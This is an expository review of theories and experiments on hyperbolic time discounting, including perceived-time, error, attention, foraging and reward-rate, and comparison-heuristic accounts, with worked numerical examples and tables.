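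### Delays that feel shorter than they are

People may misjudge the wait rather than the reward. Perceived brightness and loudness grow more slowly than the physical stimulus, often roughly with its logarithm, a relationship called the Weber–Fechner law. *Loss of self-control in intertemporal choice may be attributable to logarithmic time-perception* (Takahashi, 2005) proposes that perceived time follows the same law and that this could explain hyperbolic discounting.

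Suppose a delay of t days feels like p(t) = (1/b) ln(1 + bt) days. Short delays then feel about as long as they are, but each further day adds less. If b = 0.2, three days feel like 2.35 days, thirty feel like 9.73 and thirty-three feel like 10.14. A person who discounts exponentially at a rate r per perceived day applies the weight

e^(−r·p(t)) = e^(−(r/b) ln(1 + bt)) = (1 + bt)^(−r/b).

This is the broader family of hyperbolas that George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec formulated in 1992 and Laibson later used. It becomes the simple hyperbola when r equals b. With both at 0.2, the weight at three days is 0.625, as before. The person switches to the $60 when both rewards are a month away, because the extra three days then feel like only 0.41 of a day. Unlike the person in Gabaix and Laibson's model, this person really values later rewards less, but at a constant rate in perceived time.

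Takahashi proposed the idea but did not test it. Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, then found that people's sense of a future period's length changes too little when its actual length changes. Kim and Zauberman (2009) separated two ways this could lead to a hyperbolic pattern. People become less sensitive to each additional stretch of time, and they may also perceive the whole future as shorter or longer than other people do.

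The most direct test comes from Bradford, Dolan and Galizzi (2019), who in *Looking ahead* measured 178 people's time perception and their choices about real money, for intervals from one day to one year. Discount rates calculated from calendar time showed the usual hyperbolic decline. When calculated from each person's perceived time, the rates were essentially constant from one week onwards. People still discounted more between today and any later date, so the corrected curve looked quasi-hyperbolic. Compressed perception of long delays may therefore explain why the curve flattens over time, but not why people give extra weight to immediate rewards.

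A correlation between perceived time and choice does not show which causes which. Someone who dislikes waiting might report that a month seems long for that very reason. Experiments that change only people's attention to time can help show the direction of causation. *The Fragility of Time* (Ebert and Prelec, 2007) reports four such experiments. They made people more sensitive to delay by showing them several delays to compare, telling them to pay attention to it, or giving them a visual cue to its length, and less sensitive by putting them under time pressure. Greater sensitivity made people discount the near future less and the far future more, so their discount curves became less hyperbolic. Similar changes had little effect on how people responded to the amounts of money.

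Perceived time also depends on things unrelated to waiting. Kim, Zauberman and Bettman (2012), in *Space, Time, and Intertemporal Preferences*, found that people who had thought about a longer spatial distance judged the same future period to be longer. If thinking about a faraway city can change a person's discount rate, it is hard to regard the fitted k as a stable feature of their preferences.

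Logarithmic time that always starts from the present cannot explain subadditivity. The perceived length of a month would equal the sum of the perceived lengths of its two halves, so splitting the month would not change how much people discount over it. But people might compress each interval separately, whatever its starting date. With b = 0.2, a 30-day interval would then feel like 9.7 days, while two separate 15-day intervals would feel like 6.9 days each, or 13.9 in total. People would discount more when they judged the halves one at a time, as Read found in his subadditivity experiments. Postponing both rewards by the same amount would not change how much people discount between them, as in Glimcher and colleagues' second experiment.

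### Shrinking payments that involve no delay

If people make hyperbolic choices because the value of a delayed payment is hard to work out, they should make similar mistakes in an equally hard problem that involves no waiting. Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested this in *Complexity and Time* (2025) by giving 500 people two kinds of problem in random order. People valued delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments that had been shrunk repeatedly, such as $50 reduced by 4 percent 12 times. The correct value of that shrunken payment is $50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60. Each person faced the same 18 problems in both versions.

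For each problem, people went down a list, choosing between the delayed or shrunken payment and a sum that fell by $2 in each row. The row where they switched showed how much they thought the payment was worth. The delayed payments were hypothetical, but one in five people could earn a bonus from the tasks with real money, so mistakes with the shrunken payments could cost them money.

Time preference is irrelevant to the shrinking task, and anyone who maximised their earnings would have behaved like an exponential discounter with γ = 0.96 per step. Instead, people undervalued payments that shrank a few times and greatly overvalued those that shrank many times. Their implied annual discount rate fell with the number of steps, 86 percent as strongly as it did for real delays. Subadditivity also appeared in both tasks.

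When Enke and colleagues fitted a quasi-hyperbolic function to the shrinking task, they recovered the correct factor of 0.96 per step but also found a β of 0.85. Nothing in the task was delayed, so this β could only reflect mistakes. With delayed payments, economists would usually read the same β as strong evidence of present bias.

People who undervalued shrunken payments also tended to undervalue delayed ones. The correlation was 0.34 after the researchers controlled for differences between problems in the length of the delay and the number of steps. The same people's answers to identical questions about delay, asked several months apart, correlate about as strongly. The correlation between the tasks suggests that they share a source of error, though it leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

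The theories of blurred foresight and compressed time have trouble explaining these results, because valuing $50 shrunk 12 times doesn't require people to imagine the future or judge how long it is. Enke and colleagues therefore think people have a more general difficulty combining several pieces of information into one value, which makes their answers change too little when the delay or the number of steps changes. The theories could still hold if the errors they describe were examples of this broader insensitivity.

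### Confidence, inconsistency and added complexity

If mistakes cause the hyperbolic pattern, it should be strongest when people are unsure of their answers. After each list of choices, Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people how certain they were that the range they had given contained their true value for the delayed payment. They call a lack of this certainty "cognitive uncertainty". The question was about people's own valuations, and the instructions told them to assume that the money would arrive.

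People expressed some uncertainty about 75 percent of their decisions. In those decisions, the implied annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 as the delay grew from about one month to 84 months, compared with a factor of 2 in decisions people felt certain about. When the same list came up twice, people gave different answers 60 percent of the time, and those who did showed a similarly strong hyperbolic pattern. The delayed sums in these experiments were imaginary, but a further experiment with 500 people and real food-delivery vouchers gave similar results.

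Where people were both certain and consistent, the decline in the discount rate was only a tenth as large as in the rest of the data. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors explain at least 90 percent of the decline. This estimate assumes that these decisions show how everyone would choose without errors, but the people who made them may have differed in other ways. The estimated β was still 0.87 when people expressed no uncertainty, compared with 0.72 when they did. But uncertainty predicted hyperbolic choices even among decisions by the same person, so differences between people cannot fully explain the link.

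Finally, they made the problems harder by showing 302 people either the amounts of money or the dates as arithmetic expressions, so that $40 appeared as (4×8/2) + (8×9/2) − 12, and giving them 25 seconds for each decision. Average uncertainty rose from 22 to 35 percent, and choices became more hyperbolic. We can't tell how much the arithmetic and the time limit each contributed, because they were always used together, but neither gave people a new reason to want money sooner.

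*Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber, 2021) found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Someone who simply preferred money sooner would have less reason to take the advice.

### Could careless answers explain the result?

Oprea had used the same method in a 2024 paper on risk, in which people valued both a 10 percent chance of $25 and a certain payment of 10 percent of $25. They made similar errors with both. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in a comment on that paper and attributed the similarity to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. According to the research blog Data Colada, 21 percent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance,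 compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. Among those who got every comprehension question right, the median answer for the certain payments was correct, but the median answers for the gambles still showed the usual distortions.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the original result holds in this group when measured by the mean instead of the median. Both claims can be right if a minority of people make large errors in the same direction, which would move the mean but not the median.

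Data Colada's explanation for such errors also applies to the shrinking task. People who don't understand a problem tend to pick a row near the middle of the list, which is too high when the right answer is near the bottom and too low when it is near the top. For a $50 payment, Enke and colleagues' list ran from $50 down to $2. The next table shows what would happen if three-quarters of people answered perfectly and the rest picked rows at random, so that the random answers averaged $26.

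| Times shrunk by 4 percent | Correct value | Average answer | Implied annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $42.50 | 86 percent |
| 12 | $30.64 | $29.48 | 41 percent |
| 36 | $11.50 | $15.12 | 33 percent |
| 84 | $1.62 | $7.72 | 23 percent |

The correct rate is 39 percent in every row. Random choices by a quarter of the participants would therefore be enough to produce a steep hyperbolic pattern, even though nobody in the example has systematic difficulty with discounting. Careless people would be careless in both tasks, which could explain some of the 0.34 correlation. For the problems with the longest delays, the correct value is below the lowest sum on the list, so errors could only be overestimates.

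This weakens the claim that people simplify both problems in one particular way. It does not show that people really discount hyperbolically, because random answers would bend the curve for delayed payments in the same way. It is unclear how many other experiments have this problem. Simple choices between two options are less vulnerable, since random answers only push the results towards an even split. When George Wu used such choices to compare gambles to guaranteed payments, people treated the two quite differently. A similar experiment with delayed and shrunken payments would show how much of Enke and colleagues' result depends on the lists.

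### The part that errors do not explain

Errors of this kind have much less effect on tests with a front-end delay. These tests compare two intervals of the same length, so insensitivity to length should affect both equally. Enke and colleagues found that postponing both payments by four or six months reduced the implied annual discount rate by 4.2 percentage points, while the equivalent change in the shrinking task raised the rate by 3.8 points. With real food vouchers, the reduction was 4.1 points. It was no larger when people felt uncertain or when the researchers made the problems harder.

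People were therefore somewhat more patient when both payments were in the future, for reasons other than difficulty with the calculation. Enke and colleagues describe front-end delay tests as the better way to measure present bias, and these tests give much smaller estimates than the shape of the curve does. Even so, the tests may not measure a special desire for immediate rewards. Jang and Urminsky, in *Cross-Period Impatience*, report that time-inconsistent preferences appear reliably only when the front-end delay is long, such as several months. Someone who cared especially about the present should become more patient when both payments are postponed by much less than that. Jang and Urminsky attribute the pattern to how people divide the future into financial periods.

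Enke and colleagues studied money and food vouchers, so their conclusion may not extend to work. They suspect it does, because choices about work also require people to combine amounts and delays. But Cerrone and colleagues found present bias for effort and little or none for money in the same people. Difficulty with the calculation would not by itself explain this difference, but an underestimate of how tiring future work will be might.

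### Limited attention

A newer theory explains discounting by how people divide their attention. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (Wang, 2025) assumes that a person considers every period up to the reward, divides a fixed amount of attention among them, and gives more to periods with larger rewards. The weight on a reward is its share of that attention.

In the simplest case, the person has no other tendency to discount, and a single reward with utility u arrives after t empty periods. Wang's formula gives each empty period one unit of attention and the reward e^(u/λ) units, where λ measures how costly it is to shift attention. The reward's share is

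e^(u/λ) / (t + e^(u/λ)) = 1/(1 + t·e^(−u/λ)).

This is a hyperbola with k = e^(−u/λ), so k falls as the reward gets larger. If a reward has a k of 0.2 per day, one with twice the utility has a k of 0.04, and a three-day delay gives them weights of 0.625 and 0.893. The formula therefore also produces the magnitude effect. Wang mostly assumes that people also discount exponentially to begin with, in which case the curve is no longer an exact hyperbola.

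Increasing one reward in a sequence can draw attention away from the others. If someone will receive £30 today and £20 next month, raising the later payment to £3,020 lowers the weight they give the £30. A fixed discount function gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 whatever comes later, so it cannot produce this effect. Wang also predicts that postponing two rewards equally can make people less patient, the opposite of the usual front-end effect, if the gap between their dates is large compared with the difference in their utilities.

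When people think harder about a mediocre reward, the extra attention always raises its value in Wang's model, whereas in Gabaix and Laibson's a better forecast moves the estimate towards the truth and can lower it. There is some evidence that attention matters. Fisher (2021) used eye tracking to show that shifts in visual attention can change choices between sooner and later rewards, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 found related correlations. But most of these experiments offered only one reward per option, so they do not test whether rewards in a sequence compete.

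## Choosing by reward per unit of time

A freelancer who can do only one job at a time has a reason to prefer quick jobs, even if money next week is worth as much to them as money today. A slow job delays the start of the next one. Biologists apply the same reasoning to animals looking for food. According to optimal foraging theory, evolution favours animals that take in as much energy as possible per unit of time over the long run, so an animal should weigh the energy in a meal against the time it takes. An animal that did this perfectly could appear to discount hyperbolically while valuing later rewards as much as immediate ones.

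### What a pursuit is worth

Suppose each of the freelancer's jobs pays r and takes t days, with a gap of T days before the next. During the gaps, the freelancer earns ρ per day from odd jobs, which have to stop while a main job is under way. Each cycle of one job and one gap brings in r + ρT over t + T days, so the average daily income is

g = (r + ρT)/(t + T).

The value of the job is the immediate payment v, taking no time to earn, that would leave this average unchanged. With v in place of the job, the cycle lasts only T days, so

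(v + ρT)/T = (r + ρT)/(t + T),

which gives

v = (r − ρt)/(1 + t/T).

*The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* derives the same formula in different notation and divides the cost of time into two parts. The opportunity cost, ρt, is the income the freelancer gives up from odd jobs. The apportionment cost comes from dividing by 1 + t/T, and arises because a longer job takes up a larger share of each cycle. If the freelancer earns nothing in the gaps, only the apportionment cost remains and v = r/(1 + t/T), which is a hyperbola with k = 1/T.

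The table applies the formula to a job that takes three days.

| Gap between jobs | Income during the gap | Payment for the job | Equivalent immediate payment | Share of the full payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | None | $60 | $37.50 | 63 percent |
| 20 days | None | $60 | $52.17 | 87 percent |
| 5 days | $2 a day | $60 | $33.75 | 56 percent |
| 5 days | $2 a day | $600 | $371.25 | 62 percent |
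| 5 days | $2 a day | −$60 | −$41.25 | 69 percent |

The freelancer is equally patient in every row. A hyperbola fitted to the first two rows would have k falling from 0.2 to 0.05 per day, even though only the gap between jobs has changed. The third and fourth rows show a magnitude effect, because the $6 of lost income is a smaller share of $600 than of $60. In the last row, the job ends in a $60 loss, which shrinks less than a $60 gain does. People also tend to discount losses less than gains, which is called the sign effect.

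The formula can give a negative value, unlike an ordinary hyperbola. At $2 a day, a $60 job that takes more than thirty days has a negative value, so the freelancer should turn it down.

### Reversals without a change of plan

Seinstra, Sellitto and Kalenscher (2017), in *Rate maximization and hyperbolic discounting in human experiential intertemporal decision making*, argue that maximising the reward rate can require a preference reversal. In their example, an animal can have two items of food after 2 seconds or four after 8 seconds. The smaller meal provides 1 item per second and the larger 0.5, so the animal should take the smaller. If both meals come ten seconds later, the rates fall to 0.17 and 0.22, so the animal should switch to the larger.

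This explains why a front-end delay changes the choice, but it does not imply that the animal will reverse its choice later. Suppose it chooses the larger meal and 10 seconds pass. It should keep waiting, because another 6 seconds will bring two extra items, or 0.33 per second, which is more than the 0.22 it averages by always waiting. It would switch only if it forgot the 10 seconds it had already spent and compared the meals by the time remaining. As with Sozou's unknown hazard, a chooser who applies the theory correctly shows the front-end effect and still keeps to its original choice.

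### Why animals choose too impatiently

Animals do not maximise their reward rate in the standard choice task. Experimenters often add a pause after the smaller, sooner reward so that every trial takes the same time. An animal that maximised its long-run intake would then always choose the larger reward. *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, a review, lists many experiments in which animals did not take these pauses into account. It also reports that the interval between trials did not affect choices in the way that reward-rate maximisation predicts.

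Animals do much better when they take or leave a single offer than when they choose between two pursuits. *The value of initiating a pursuit* explains the difference with the malapportionment hypothesis, which holds that animals correctly judge how fast they gain rewards inside and outside a pursuit, but give too little weight to the time they spend outside it (T). This error can affect a choice between two pursuits, which depends on T, but not a take-it-or-leave-it decision, which depends only on whether r − ρt is positive.

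Suppose an animal gains 0.3 drops of juice per second during a ten-second gap between offers. The next table shows the values of two offers when the animal judges the gap correctly and when it treats the gap as four seconds long.

| Gap the animal assumes | 2 drops after 2 seconds | 5 drops after 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (correct) | 1.17 | 1.44 |
| 4 seconds | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Both values are positive in each row, so the animal would rightly accept either offer on its own. But when it underestimates the gap, it wrongly chooses the smaller reward. The hypothesis fits the known pattern well, but this error was chosen to fit it, so the hypothesis's further predictions are a better test. One is that magnitude and sign effects should be weaker in animals than in a perfect rate maximiser.

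### Monkeys that are patient when they forage

Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys a choice task and a foraging task in the same sessions. In the choice task, coloured bars on a screen showed each reward's size and its delay, which was at most six seconds. A blank period after the reward extended every trial to six seconds, and the next trial began one second later.

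The monkeys' fitted discount rate, k, ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a reward lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. If k equals 1/T, where T is the time between a reward and the next choice, the monkeys chose as if T were only 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. After an immediate reward, it was actually about seven seconds.

In the foraging task, a monkey could stay in a "patch" or leave it. Staying brought juice after 0.6 seconds, but the amount started at 333 microlitres and fell by about 22 each time. Leaving took 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds and brought no juice, but restored the reward to its full size. To get the most juice per second, a monkey should leave when the next reward would add less per second than its overall average. With an eight-second delay for leaving, and ignoring reaction times, a monkey that leaves after nine rewards averages about 90 microlitres per second. A tenth reward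 would add only about 79 per second, so it should leave after nine. A monkey that discounted steeply would stay longer, because leaving postpones the next drink.

All four monkeys left at close to the best time. One monkey's timing did not differ significantly from it, two left slightly early, and one left slightly late. When Blanchard and Hayden removed extreme cases that were probably accidental exits, three monkeys stayed slightly too long. The k from the choice task predicted that every monkey would stay far longer than it did. The foraging formula predicted their behaviour better, with no parameters fitted to their choices. The monkeys also did not stay longer in their patches on days when they chose more impatiently.

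Blanchard and Hayden think the monkeys did not understand the blank period in the choice task. Lack of practice was probably not the reason, since the one monkey new to that task had completed more than 10,000 training trials. But in other experiments, animals became more patient when a cue or a small extra reward made the pause more noticeable. *Time discounting and time preference in animals* (Hayden, 2016) concludes more broadly that there is very little evidence that animals choose sooner rewards because they are impulsive. The monkeys' results may have other explanations, such as better forecasts of reward in a more natural task. Whatever the explanation, k did not measure a general dislike of delay in these animals.

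### Rats that discount in both tasks

*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence for the opposite view. Rats pressed a lever for shrinking amounts of sugar water and could poke their noses into a hole to move to a fresh patch. They followed the broad predictions of foraging theory. For example, they stayed for about two more rewards per patch when moving took 30 seconds instead of 10. But they also stayed too long, by more than three rewards on average in that experiment.

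Further experiments showed that the rats cared about delay itself. When Kane and colleagues doubled both the rewards and the delays, which left the reward rates unchanged, the rats stayed for about two more rewards. In another experiment, the researchers moved three seconds of each trial from after the reward to before it. This did not affect the reward rate either, but the rats left more than two rewards earlier.

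An animal that ignored pauses after rewards might also behave this way. Kane and colleagues therefore lengthened the pause from 3 to 12 seconds for a new group of eight rats. These rats left earlier, as foraging theory predicts, and the longer pause did not significantly change how much they overstayed. In a later choice task, the same rats became less willing to wait for the larger reward as its delay grew, even when a shorter pause afterwards kept the reward rate the same.

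Kane and colleagues compared ten models of the foraging data, including ones in which rats dislike leaving a patch, value each extra drop less or misjudge time. A quasi-hyperbolic model fitted best in both tasks, even after adjusting for its extra parameters. It is a weighted average of a fast and a slow exponential, like the earlier two-rate example, and does not use Laibson's one-time penalty. This supports discounting in rats but does not show that their brains contain a single discount function.

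The model's predictions only partly carried over from one task to the other. For three of the eight rats, parameters fitted to foraging predicted choices better than parameters fitted to the choices themselves. For all eight, parameters fitted to choices predicted foraging less well than parameters fitted to foraging did.

Kane and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier studies had found no common discount function: the studies had tried only simple exponentials and hyperbolas, and most had estimated discounting from the next reward alone. Taking later rewards into account lowered the rats' estimated discount rates, but it made predictions of foraging worse for six of the eight rats. The rats' choices had already implied shorter stays than they actually made, and lower discount rates predict even shorter ones. The same correction might improve predictions for monkeys, whose choices had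 implied stays that were much too long.

Maximising the reward rate cannot fully explain the rats' behaviour, because they responded to delays that left the rate unchanged. But a discount function that fitted the monkeys' behaviour in one task gave badly wrong predictions for another.

### People who have to sit and wait

*Adaptive intertemporal preferences in foraging-style environments* points out that most studies of human discounting do not make people experience what they lose by waiting. Seinstra and colleagues made 81 participants experience this loss by having them choose repeatedly between 5 cents after a few seconds and 10 cents after a longer wait, in blocks of fixed length. A person who took the smaller reward could move on to the next trial sooner.

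In this setting, apparent impatience can earn more money. Each trial included seven seconds of other pauses, so 5 cents after 9 seconds came to about 0.31 cents per second. Ten cents came to 0.36 cents per second after a 21-second wait but only 0.26 after 31 seconds. Someone who wanted the most money should therefore have waited for the 10 cents when the delay was 21 seconds but not when it was 31. Seinstra and colleagues found that maximising the reward rate fitted people's choices better than hyperbolic discounting in every condition, both when people chose between two rewards and when they received 5 cents first and then decided whether to stay for 5 more.

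The format of the choice may still matter. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) reports two experiments in which people chose more optimally when the options resembled a foraging problem. But both studies suggest that people can take the value of time into account when they can see that waiting uses it up.

### Why the account does not extend easily to months

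A person waiting three days for $60 can work, eat and see friends in the meantime. If waiting doesn't reduce the person's income, the opportunity cost ρt drops out of the freelancer's formula. *The value of initiating a pursuit* shows that this leaves r/(1 + t/T), which is still a hyperbola. The paper suggests that people seem more patient than animals partly because animals usually have nothing else to do during an experimental delay.

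However, the remaining hyperbola assumes that the next opportunity cannot arrive until T days after the person receives the current reward. If a new offer instead arrives every T days, even while the person is waiting for an earlier payment, choosing $60 in three days over $50 today adds $10 per offer and delays nothing else. This raises the long-run average by $10/T per day, so a person maximising that average would always choose the larger reward, however long the delay.

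Most choices about delayed money are like this, or come up only once. The person could invest the $50 in the meantime, but at 5 percent annual interest it would earn about two cents in three days. Thaler's survey gives a k of about 4 per year, which would mean a T of three months, but nothing in the survey happens every three months.

People might instead rank delayed payments by amount per unit of time, carrying over a rule that works well when waiting blocks other activities to cases where waiting doesn't block them. Their choices would then be hyperbolic, even though the rule earned them less. Without independent evidence that people use this rule, T is just another name for 1/k. An experiment could provide that evidence by changing the gap between offers and checking whether k changes with it.

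Comparisons between short and long delays give the idea mixed support. Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2021) found no correlation between people's discounting in a task with real waits and in one with hypothetical delays. Anxiety was related to choices only in the task with real waits, which also suggests that the two tasks involve different processes. Lukinova and colleagues found that people who were more patient over seconds tended to be more patient over days, but this could have many causes, so it does not show that people were maximising a reward rate in either case.

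The foraging account is more plausible for decisions in which waiting keeps a person from doing other things, such as whether to stay in a queue or finish a long training course. Someone who leaves early may value the later reward in full but have something better to do with the time.

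## Choosing without computing a present value

A person who ranks rewards by amount per unit of time still scores each option separately, but people can also choose without doing so. Offered $50 today or $60 in three days, someone might think that $10 is good pay for a short wait and take the $60, without working out what $60 in three days is worth now. Someone else might take the $50 out of habit, because accepting money on the spot has usually turned out well. Neither person has applied a discount function, though an economist could fit one to their choices.

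### Judging what seems similar

Rubinstein's *“Economics and Psychology”?* proposes that people choose between dated payments in three steps. They first check whether one payment is both larger and sooner, and take it if so. Otherwise, they compare the delays and the amounts. If only the delays seem similar, they take the larger payment, and if only the amounts seem similar, they take the sooner one. If neither step settles the choice, they use some other criterion, which Rubinstein does not specify.

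Most people would probably see 30 and 33 days as similar and $50 and $60 as different, so they would plan to wait for the $60. Today and three days from now seem less alike, so the second step doesn't settle the choice, and the person may well take the $50. This produces a front-end effect, and a preference reversal if the person repeats the steps when the $50 comes due.

Rubinstein tested the idea with pairs of questions for which hyperbolic discounting rules out certain combinations of answers. In each row of the table, one trade involves a single day and the other a much longer wait.

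| One-day trade | Longer trade | Refused the one-day wait | Refused the longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $467.00 on June 16, 2005, or $467.39 a day later | $467.00 on June 17, 2004, or $607.07 a year later | 54 percent | 45 percent |
| Pay $960 for a stereo in 60 days, or $2 less a day later | Pay $1,080 for a stereo tomorrow, or $120 less 60 days later | 43 percent | 31 percent |

Under hyperbolic discounting, a day's delay matters less the further away it is. Someone who won't wait a distant day for 39 cents should therefore not wait any nearer day for 39 cents, and should refuse to wait the 365 days of a year for anything up to $142.35. Students were offered only $140.07 to wait a year, so at least as many should have refused that as refused the one-day wait, but fewer did. Each student answered only one of these two questions, and Rubinstein calculates that random answers would give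 such a result about 3 percent of the time. The same students answered the stereo questions two weeks apart, and about a quarter of those who answered both refused the one-day delay but accepted the 60-day delay.

In another experiment, Princeton students chose between four payments of $1,000 spread over several months and four payments of $997, each a month earlier. Two weeks later, they chose between just the last pair, $1,000 on December 1 or $997 on November 1. A hyperbolic discounter who would give up $3 to get the December payment a month sooner should do the same for the nearer payments. Of the 81 students who answered both questions, 42 gave up the $3 on the single payment, but 19 of those 42 had chosen the four $1,000 payments two weeks earlier.

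These results count against a fixed hyperbola more clearly than they support the similarity rule. Subadditivity would also lead people to want proportionally more for waiting one day than for waiting a year. The similarity rule also doesn't specify what counts as similar. To explain the stereo choices, Rubinstein supposes that $958 and $960 seem more alike than 60 and 61 days, which is reasonable because the sums differ by 0.2 percent and the delays by 1.7 percent. But in the first experiment, in 2002, the delays until the two dates in 2005 differed by only about 0.1 percent, almost as little as the two sums did. The rule explains those choices only if people thought the sums were similar and the dates were not, and nobody asked them whether they did.

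### A comparison that reproduces the hyperbola

Marc Scholten and Daniel Read's trade-off model, published in 2010, treats similarity as a matter of degree. A person weighs how much larger the later payment seems against how much longer the wait seems, and chooses the option with the greater advantage. Ericson, White and colleagues (2015) explain in *Money Earlier or Later?* that the model assumes people become less sensitive to both money and time as the quantities grow.

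A simplified version shows how close this can come to discounting. Suppose perceived amounts grow with the logarithm of the actual amounts, and perceived delays follow the curve from Takahashi's theory, p(t) = (1/b) ln(1 + bt). The person waits if

ln(A₂/A₁) > c·[p(t₂) − p(t₁)],

where c is the importance of time relative to money. Let b and c both be 0.2. The step from $50 to $60 then counts for 0.18. The step from today to three days from now counts for 0.47, so the person takes the $50. The step from 30 to 33 days counts for only 0.08, so in that case the person takes the $60.

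Raising e to the power of each side turns the rule into

A₂/A₁ > (1 + 0.2t₂)/(1 + 0.2t₁).

A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day would wait under exactly the same condition. Someone who compares money with money and time with time would therefore make the same choice between any two delayed sums as someone who calculates two present values. The fitted k would describe both people's choices equally well, but the first person never computes what $60 in three days is worth today.

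The full model matches the hyperbola less closely. Its function for perceived amounts is less curved than a logarithm, so the gap between $500 and $600 seems larger than the gap between $50 and $60, which produces a magnitude effect. It also lets people discount a period differently depending on whether they judge it whole or in parts. These differences make it possible to test the theory using choices alone.

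### Four comparisons and a weighted sum

Ericson and colleagues proposed a still simpler model, the intertemporal choice heuristics (ITCH) model. It assumes that people make four easy comparisons: the difference between the amounts, that difference relative to the average amount, the difference between the delays, and that difference relative to the average delay. Each comparison gets a weight, and the weighted sum determines how likely the person is to wait:

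z = w₀ + w₁(A₂ − A₁) + w₂(A₂ − A₁)/A* + w₃(t₂ − t₁) + w₄(t₂ − t₁)/t*

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A* is the average of the two amounts, t* is the average of the two delays, and w₀ is a general leaning towards or away from waiting. In Ericson and colleagues' example, w₀ is zero, both money weights are 0.1 and both time weights are −0.1. The table applies these weights to a choice between $10 and $20.

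| Comparison | $10 today or $20 tomorrow | $10 in 10 days or $20 in 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in dollars | 0.1 × 10 = 1.000 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.000 |
| Relative difference in dollars | 0.1 × 0.667 = 0.067 | 0.1 × 0.667 = 0.067 |
| Difference in days | −0.1 × 1 = −0.100 | −0.1 × 1 = −0.100 |
| Relative difference in days | −0.1 × 2 = −0.200 | −0.1 × 0.095 = −0.010 |
| Sum, z | 0.767 | 0.957 |
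| Chance of waiting | 68 percent | 72 percent |

Only the relative difference in days changes when both payments move further away. It always equals 2 when the sooner payment is immediate, whether the later one comes in a day or a year. The model therefore puts a fixed penalty on waiting whenever the sooner payment is immediate, much like the β in quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If the weight on this comparison is −0.5 instead of −0.1, the model predicts that 43 percent of people will choose $60 in three days over $50 today, and that 66 percent will choose the $60 when both payments are thirty days further off.

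The magnitude effect comes from the absolute difference in dollars. With the original weights, the chance of choosing $200 in a day over $100 now is over 99 percent, compared with 68 percent for choosing $20 in a day over $10 now.

To compare the models, Ericson and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and gave each 25 hypothetical choices. Five groups saw the offers worded differently. The later payment could appear, for example, as $10, as $5 plus an additional $5, or as $5 plus an additional 100 percent. The researchers fitted each model to a random three-quarters of the choices and used it to predict the remaining quarter, repeating this 100 times. A model with more parameters can fit past data better just by being flexible, but that does not help it predict new choices.

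The ITCH model, the trade-off model and a third heuristic model all predicted people's choices better than exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting in all five groups. The ITCH model did slightly better than the other two. Its weights followed a similar pattern in every group, though relative differences in money counted for more when the wording emphasised them, as one would expect. The result is more striking because two of the four researchers, Laibson and Cohen, had argued in 2004 that the brain has separate systems corresponding to the two parts of the quasi-hyperbolic function.

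An important weakness of the test, however, is that the researchers estimated one set of parameters for everybody in the main comparison. A group of hyperbolic discounters with different values of k would not follow any single hyperbola, just as an average of different exponentials is not exponential. The discounting models may therefore have done badly partly because they used one k for a varied group. Settling this would require fitting each person separately, which is difficult with only 25 choices per person.

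Even if a model predicted every choice correctly, we would still need evidence about the process to know how people choose. Hayden and Niv cited people's habit of comparing options one attribute at a time, which fits the heuristic models. Dianna Amasino and colleagues reported in 2019 that a model in which amounts and delays influence the decision separately described young adults' choices better than one in which people value each option first. Eye tracking showed that the more patient people compared quickly within an attribute and prioritized the amounts. So there is fairly good evidence that many people compare attributes when both options are on a screen in front of them. It is less informative about decisions such as whether to start saving for retirement, where nobody has laid out the amounts and dates side by side.

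### Influences that grow out of past rewards

Shard theory, the view behind Pope and Turner's doubt about discount functions, explains people's choices by what they have learned. CHAI gives the example of someone who finds seeing a friend smile rewarding. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, which makes them more likely to recur in similar situations. Pope and Turner call the result a shard. They compare what happens when several shards are active at once to bidding, in which each shard raises or lowers the chance of a particular plan.

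Lampreys, which are primitive fish, seem to choose in roughly this way. Separate regions of a lamprey's brain each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or building a nest, with varying strength. Another structure, the striatum, then lets the most strongly promoted behaviour proceed. The strengths must be comparable, as Ainslie argued for all competing behaviours, but they can depend on what the animal senses at the time, without any calculation based on delay.

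Pope and Turner apply the theory to a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle of a supermarket. On their account, seeing the sweets activates an influence towards buying them. This influence is weak elsewhere in the shop, so influences towards healthy choices, which can shape plans, lead the shopper to stay away. If the shopper simply weighed pleasure against health, avoiding the aisle would be pointless, because they could walk down it and buy nothing.

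A hyperbolic discounter might do the same. Someone who expects to want sweets more once they are within reach has a reason to keep them out of reach, like Ainslie's three pigeons. The two explanations make different predictions when the delay stays the same and only the cues change. Sweets in a glass jar and an opaque one may be equally quick to eat, so any D(t) gives them the same weight, but shard theory predicts that the glass jar will be more tempting. Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations because the delay and the cues changed together.

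In their other example, people often prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow, but prefer the $505 when both payments are delayed by a year. Any hyperbolic discounter with a k above 0.01 per day would choose this way. Pope and Turner suggest that choices with immediate consequences may activate different shards from choices with distant ones, because people have had different experiences of immediate and delayed gratification. If so, the two choices come from different influences, and there is no reason to expect one discount function to fit both.

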